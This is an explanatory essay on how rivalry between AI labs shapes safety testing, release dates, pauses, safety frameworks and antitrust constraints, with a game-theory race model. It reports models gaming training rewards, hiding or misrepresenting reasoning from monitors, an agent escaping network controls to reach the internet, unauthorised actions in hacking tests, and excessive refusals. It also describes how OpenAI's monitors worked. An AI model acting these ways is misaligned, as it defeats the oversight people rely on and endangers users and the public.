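OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could talk aloud with users, on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into about a week. Staff complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

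The Wall Street Journal added in September that the testers had only nine days and worked up to 20 hours a day, because executives wanted to launch before Google's event. It also reported that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

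OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, three months after the launch. The company rated the model's overall risk as medium because of its persuasiveness, and its safety framework at the time allowed medium-risk models to be released. Longer testing would therefore probably not have stopped the release. But OpenAI set the date before it had the results, and it would have had little time to respond if they had been worse. OpenAI was competing for customers' attention, and no report of the episode mentions hiring.

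### Testing times and late system cards in 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to examine its newest models. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. For o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April, some testers had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it tested most thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

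OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the report, gives a similar explanation. OpenAI could improve its models more often than before, so it wanted tests that could keep up. Under the framework, every covered model goes through automated tests. If the results stay below set levels, the company's Safety Advisory Group may approve the model without the slower checks ("deep dives"), which can include attacks by human experts or work in a biology laboratory.

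A week of automated testing may cover more dangers than a month of manual testing did in 2022, so shorter testing times don't prove that the tests became worse. But automation helps only with dangers that someone has already thought of and written a test for. According to the GPT-4 tester, people had needed two months to find some of the dangers.

Several models also came out that year before their system cards, or without one. OpenAI released its research assistant, deep research, on 2 February and the card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and its card three weeks later, saying the first version had been experimental. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card in August.

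Without the cards, outsiders had no way to check what the companies had found, even though customers were already using the models. The companies may still have run the tests, and none of them blamed a rival for the delay.

By the end of 2025 Google had caught up, and OpenAI was now responding to Google. Nolan reports that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals and that OpenAI declared its own "code red". According to the Wall Street Journal, executives then released GPT-5.2 in December over the objections of some employees who wanted more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. The employees reportedly wanted to improve the model's quality rather than its safety, so this was a case of rushing the product more than the safety review.

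### Safety promises that depend on rivals

A lab under pressure can shorten its tests without changing its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also state in their safety frameworks that they may accept weaker safeguards because of what competitors do.

| Date | Lab | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models, except in an extreme emergency |
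| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level without equivalent ones |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards, on certain conditions, if a rival lacks comparable ones |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause on its own |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Brings in version 3.4, which keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors |
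| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Announces that it will revise its framework |

OpenAI's clause applies when a rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It may then relax its own requirements for the same kind of danger, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's and share evidence that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared. OpenAI is not known to have used it.

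The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm when a criminal can use another company's model instead. If a rival's model already explains how to attack a power station, OpenAI protects few people by refusing. This argument is much weaker when the danger is a lab losing control of its own model, because a second uncontrolled model adds to the risk whatever the first one does. The clause still covers all the dangers OpenAI tracks, including AI that improves itself, for which OpenAI would have to rely on its own judgement that the overall risk had not grown.

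The condition that OpenAI stay stricter than its rival also protects less than it seems to. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 of 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 and still be stricter. Another lab could then point to OpenAI and lower its safeguards too. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this practice could weaken standards collectively.

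*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that promise with plans for safety work, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports.

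In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to TIME, the new policy commits Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It commits the company to delay development only if its leaders think both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

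OpenAI's written policy is now stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI has fixed requirements, which it can lower only after a rival has done something dangerous. Its framework also requires it to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified suitable safeguards. According to TIME, Anthropic does not have to delay if it is only level with its competitors. Anthropic's policy requires more disclosure, which helps outsiders judge its decisions but does not itself hold back a model.

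Anthropic also gives a reason beyond sales, saying that a responsible lab that falls behind loses the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. That argument can justify almost any release needed to keep up, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic released a model for that reason or just to keep customers.

### Mythos and Astra

Labs have also held models back while competing hard. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic wanted companies that maintain important software to fix their systems first. Anthropic's trustees reportedly advised on the decision.

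Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By early September, Anthropic had updated its Mythos and Fable models in response to customer complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The update shows that rivalry for customers continues after a careful launch, though making a model refuse less isn't necessarily unsafe, since many refusals block harmless requests.

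Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos, but probably not much of its research lead, because a lab can keep using a model it doesn't sell. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding, AI agent tasks and producing data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 may not be a case of restraint.

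OpenAI gave up more that summer, because it slowed the training as well as the release. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level in hacking. It expanded its tests and stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Its framework required safeguards at that level even during development, so a written promise seems to have changed what the lab did.

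Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and was testing the safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It required automated monitors to watch its stronger models whenever they used tools in training or tests. These monitors used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity they checked. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and OpenAI expected them to pause the work if they could not.

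Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which said its guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. There was reason to doubt that, because the British government's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models in hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Only two involved an OpenAI model. These counts come from one set of tests, so they do not show which company was safer overall, but they show that Anthropic's models had similar problems.

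By 1 September OpenAI was ready to announce that it would soon release Astra broadly, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Both companies were then planning stock market listings. Axios describes them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and to convince governments that their models were not too dangerous. Competition for capital does not always favour speed, because a second disaster like the Hugging Face attack could have damaged a listing more than a delay of a few weeks would have.

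The next pause followed within the month. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, testing and all tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). When OpenAI argued that the training was safe, it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The pause ended on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the safeguards the company now applies from training to release, including a ban on live internet access in frontier training.

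Both pauses came after OpenAI had lost control of models during tests. They show that a lab can pause even when its main competitor says it has no need to, but they don't show that a lab would pause before an accident. The government may also have influenced the timing. In August the Trump administration was working on a process for examining models before release, and OpenAI told the administration about the planned delay to Astra. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives complained to Axios in June about officials deciding case by case who could use the strongest models.

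### Doubts about the strongest unreleased models

By November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether to release some models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

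The sources described models that learn to cheat in training when cheating earns a higher reward. They also said that some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it. This would make releases harder to approve, because the tests depend partly on reading that reasoning.

Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) in September said companies also keep building because they fear "less responsible" competitors. The researcher added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

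OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed pre-training of one recent model to improve security.

Mills's report is strong evidence of a serious dispute, because so many people described it and neither company denied it. But the sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no number for "many employees". The sources also describe what they expect their executives to do and don't report a decision to release a model against advice. Anthropic is right that keeping a model inside the company removes only part of the danger, because unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

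### Does competition for researchers change release dates?

Competition for researchers could bring model releases forward or delay them in several ways. Most obviously, losing people it needs could delay a project. Gemini 3.5 Pro looks like an example. Google presented it in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. Shazeer, one of its leaders, left in mid-June, and Google missed the June date and another in mid-July.

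However, three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the model was late because Google had neglected the model's coding ability. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. If they are right, rivalry for customers delayed this model by drawing Google's attention away from coding. The delay then frustrated staff and gave some of them a reason to leave, so the connection is at least partly that late models lead to departures.

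Meta may be another example. In 2025 it postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, and the Wall Street Journal reported that its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. By then, 11 of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper had left, according to Business Insider. Their experience might have helped, but a newer team had built Llama 4, and nobody has shown that the departures caused the delay. Departures probably do slow some projects, because so much knowledge about training is unwritten. Google's quick recovery with Gemini 4 suggests that a large lab can make up the time.

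Researchers may also press for a release because they want people to use what they have built. Shazeer left Google in 2021 for this reason, but Google still kept its chatbots private for more than a year and launched Bard only when ChatGPT threatened its search business. In the disputes over ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the employees whose views became public wanted more time before launch. That may be partly because employees who are happy with a launch date have little reason to talk to reporters.

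Managers might also release a model early because researchers like to work at the leading lab. There is some evidence of this preference, since staff gave frustration at being behind as one reason for the departures from Google. A successful launch can also raise a private lab's valuation and make its shares more appealing, so competition for researchers and for capital can both encourage earlier releases. But no published document or testimony shows a manager choosing an earlier date to hire or keep researchers. Such a motive would be hard to detect, because a launch also brings in customers and pleases investors.

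A lab may be able to show recruits that it is ahead without releasing a model. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems. Researchers who want to work with the most capable models now have a reason to join these labs regardless of what the labs sell.

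## Why does a lab that fears the risks not slow down alone?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on every leading AI company, including his own, to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. Second, after the Hugging Face attack, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, behaving just as badly, could take over the entire internet.

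He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check a lab's work but does not slow the lab down. Mowshowitz also found in the company's prospectus that Anthropic will let the evaluators in but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

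### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's reasons for not slowing down alone are partly commercial. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yet this is the development that its chief executive, Amodei, most wants to slow. He wrote in September that labs should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast.

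A lab that slowed down would still owe money for its chips. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations for the year from October 2026 come to about $5.9 billion a month, and it must pay much of that whether or not it trains anything. It could use the spare chips to serve customers, but customers would have less reason to stay once a rival offered a better model. Researchers who want to work on the leading model might also leave.

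Labs also argue that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) accept this argument in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls the pace of AI. They write that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, while the world would be no safer.

If a cautious lab slowed down alone, the effect on safety would depend on which company took its place. The Future of Life Institute grades OpenAI as only somewhat less careful than Anthropic, so the world would lose little safety if Anthropic's customers and researchers moved there, but much more if they moved to xAI. The argument against slowing down alone is therefore weaker when a lab's nearest rivals take similar precautions.

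Amodei also argues that a leading lab can make its rivals more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works partly through hiring. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

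If Amodei is right, competition for researchers rewards caution. But he runs a company that benefits from this account, and he names no specific practice or rival. A company can also be interested in a practice without adopting it. In one public case that partly fits, Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators soon after Amodei did, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. But OpenAI had its own reason to do this after the Hugging Face attack, and nothing shows that it was worried about recruits.

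### The objection that each lab speeds up the rest

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and the labs' history supports this. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI, but neither Google nor OpenAI stopped, so each new lab added to the competition. Rumours about Anthropic's chatbot may have hurried the release of ChatGPT.

Nobody can know how fast AI would have developed without Anthropic. OpenAI had already built GPT-3 and Google had its own chatbots, so the race would probably have happened anyway, perhaps a little later. Anthropic has also published safety research that other labs can use. Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

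In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked for a slower race. A slowdown could have helped Anthropic keep its lead. That gives outsiders a reason to examine the terms closely, though the proposal could still be right even if it serves Anthropic's interests.

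The strategy also rests on the belief that labs can build very powerful AI safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. Amodei also doesn't say in general terms what evidence would change his mind, so it is hard to tell how firm the promise to stop is.

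### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses game theory to study how much safety competing teams would give up. It came out two years before OpenAI was founded.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

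A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and e is 1. The leader has a capability of 1 and its rival has 0.4, so the lead is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.4. The rival could match that only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain.

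If the leader instead chose 0.8, its score would fall to 0.2, and the rival could win with a safety level just below 0.2. The risk of disaster would then be more than 80%, but with e at 1 the rival would prefer even a small chance of success to the leader's victory. The highest safety level the leader can choose without letting the rival win is therefore 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. With a lead of only 0.3, the highest level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

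The same reasoning works for any level of enmity, e. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the rival must accept a safety level just below s minus the lead, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it holds back, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It will therefore hold back as long as s is no greater than the lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.3, halving the enmity to 0.5 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

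This result contradicts the strongest version of the labs' argument, that no lab can slow down at all on its own. A leading lab can slow down by as much as its lead allows. Anthropic's safety policy reflects a similar idea, since its commitment to delay applies only if the company's leaders think it is ahead.

### More teams and more information

The number of teams and what they know about one another also matter. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when enmity is at its maximum and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

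| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In a race among five teams, a team that knows nothing about capabilities expects a one-in-five chance of winning. Cutting its precautions adds danger only if it wins, so it loses little by cutting them. When every team's capability is public, adding teams makes it more likely that the second team is close behind the first. But extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

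Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak may take risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival may drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race was always safest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Today's labs know much more than that, since they can test one another's released models.

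### How moving staff could change the lead

The race model doesn't include employees, but it suggests one way competition for researchers could affect safety. If researchers left the leading team for its rival and took enough unpublished knowledge with them to cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of disaster in the example would rise from 40% to 70%.

Researchers can also move to the lab that is already ahead, which would widen its lead and let it be more careful. Anthropic has gained many more engineers from OpenAI and DeepMind than it has lost to them. If it was ahead, those hires may have made it easier to slow down, though it would still have had to choose to. All of this is inference, because nobody has measured how much capability moves with a researcher. A large lab may also replace the knowledge it loses quickly, as Google seems to have done with Gemini 4.

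### What the race model leaves out

In the race model, labs compete once and one wins. Real labs release one AI system after another, so a lab that falls behind can recover. Any disaster in the race model is final, but real labs can also learn from accidents too small to end the race. For example, OpenAI slowed its training after the Hugging Face attack.

In the race model, precautions only slow a team down. In practice, they can also make a product more reliable or protect a company from lawsuits, and a reputation for care can attract staff. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertainty about capabilities and safety levels, varying levels of enmity between teams, and the gradual way a real race develops. The model also leaves out investors and governments.

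The percentages are therefore not forecasts for real labs. The more useful conclusions are that competitors have less room for caution when they are close and hostile, and that an agreement could help all of them.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements that would move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium. In their model, if every team chose complete safety, the most capable team would still win and nobody would cause a disaster. But if that team led by 0.3 in capability, a rival could win by secretly lowering its safety level from 1 to just below 0.7. An agreement would therefore need some way to detect cheating, which is one purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators.

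OpenAI proposed such an agreement on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) surpasses humans. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that labs would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a machine-assisted summary, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a lab would have to do to pass.

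According to the same summary, OpenAI said that its pause in training and testing hurt it competitively, and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI has an interest in making its restraint look like a sacrifice, but it is one of the few companies with recent experience of such a pause.

OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If the probability were one in five, its perplexity would be 5.

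Perplexity has a serious weakness as a safety limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could respect a perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous model. A limit that mainly held back pre-training might even push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The other tests would have to detect dangerous capabilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

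The race model also suggests a risk in publishing comparable capability figures without agreeing on limits. Labs will know more exactly how close their rivals are, and those with a small lead may feel they have to hurry. The figures become useful for safety once the labs also agree on what to do when a model reaches a threshold.

### The antitrust lawsuit

American competition law makes it risky for labs to agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several labs agree to delay their models, they can look like a cartel restricting supply. A lab may still delay a release on its own, but that kind of slowdown puts it at the greatest disadvantage.

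Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can discourage labs from cooperating on safety. He lists possible forms of cooperation, including testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Lawfare considers an agreed pause the hardest case. It quotes one market-leading AI company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. To act on that offer, the companies would need to discuss terms, and the discussion could become antitrust evidence against them.

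Amodei recognised the problem in his September essay. He wrote that the government did not have to take part in talks between labs but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported his proposals the same day. Altman later said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

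Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which includes the former xAI. They claim the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, so subscribers would get less for their money. They want to represent other subscribers across the country and are asking for triple their losses and a court order (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

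The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait as a sign of intent. They also cite Chris Lehane, who confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Public support for an essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed plan with dates and limits would be. The suit may still make executives more careful about what they say to one another, including about safety.

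Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration saw as an attempt to keep out competitors. The exemption looked hard to get. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks.

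A narrower exemption might have a better chance of passing. A bipartisan bill introduced in July by Senators Banks and Schiff would protect labs that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such sharing could help labs stop an attack, but the bill would not let them agree to slow down.

Some lawyers think antitrust law already lets labs cooperate more than the labs assume. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes protect joint safety work to different degrees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether safety cooperation between competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators. Guidance could settle whether labs may share test results, but it would be less reassuring to companies planning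 to delay their best products together, because private customers could still sue.

### State laws and whistleblowers

A law that applies to every lab avoids much of this problem, because the labs don't have to agree with one another to obey it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. That maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of its latest reported quarter.

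Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

These laws make it harder for a lab to gain an advantage by hiding its test results or an accident. But they let each lab decide how much safety its framework requires, and they don't require a lab to wait when its rivals are moving too fast. A careful lab that delays a model for two months can still lose customers to a rival that publishes a weaker framework and follows it.

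SB 53, as California enacted it in 2025, also protects whistleblowers, which makes caution less risky for individual employees. A developer may not punish staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This narrow protection would probably not have covered Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training and took his warning to the public. It also does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak was about his communication with METR.

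### Which measures would make caution cheaper?

A binding speed limit for all frontier labs would do the most to reduce what a lab loses by being cautious. Amodei included one in the legislative outline he published in November, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and broader rules for pacing AI development. If every lab had to slow down, customers could not switch to a faster one. Researchers who want to work on the most advanced models would have less reason to leave a careful employer, and investors would have fewer faster rivals to fund. Labs would still owe money for chips they had already ordered, so those with the largest contracts might resist or ask for a long transition.

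An American law would not bind labs in China, though. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei says the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline does not limit what either country builds.

Voluntary limits like those OpenAI proposed could bring some of the same benefits sooner, if the labs could measure capability and verify compliance. They would help less if a major lab stayed out. Zuckerberg has rejected coordination, and if Meta stayed out, it could recruit researchers frustrated by the limits at other labs. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the labs' competitive executives would form a lasting cartel. An antitrust waiver would not by itself save any lab money, but it would reduce the legal risk of negotiating an agreement.

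Labs could try to protect a slower competitor by promising not to hire its staff, but such a promise could break antitrust law. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies end agreements not to recruit one another's employees. A promise like this would also weaken researchers' bargaining power and make it harder for them to leave over safety.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest an easier first step that a lab could take alone. The lab would name the person responsible for each important decision, say who can stop the work, and publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check it. This would not require a delay or reveal technical secrets, so the lab should lose few customers or staff. It would mainly help outsiders see whether the lab's checks were falling behind.

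Whistleblower laws help people who want to object and keep their jobs. None of these measures would compensate someone who gives up shares to resign over safety, as Coxon did.
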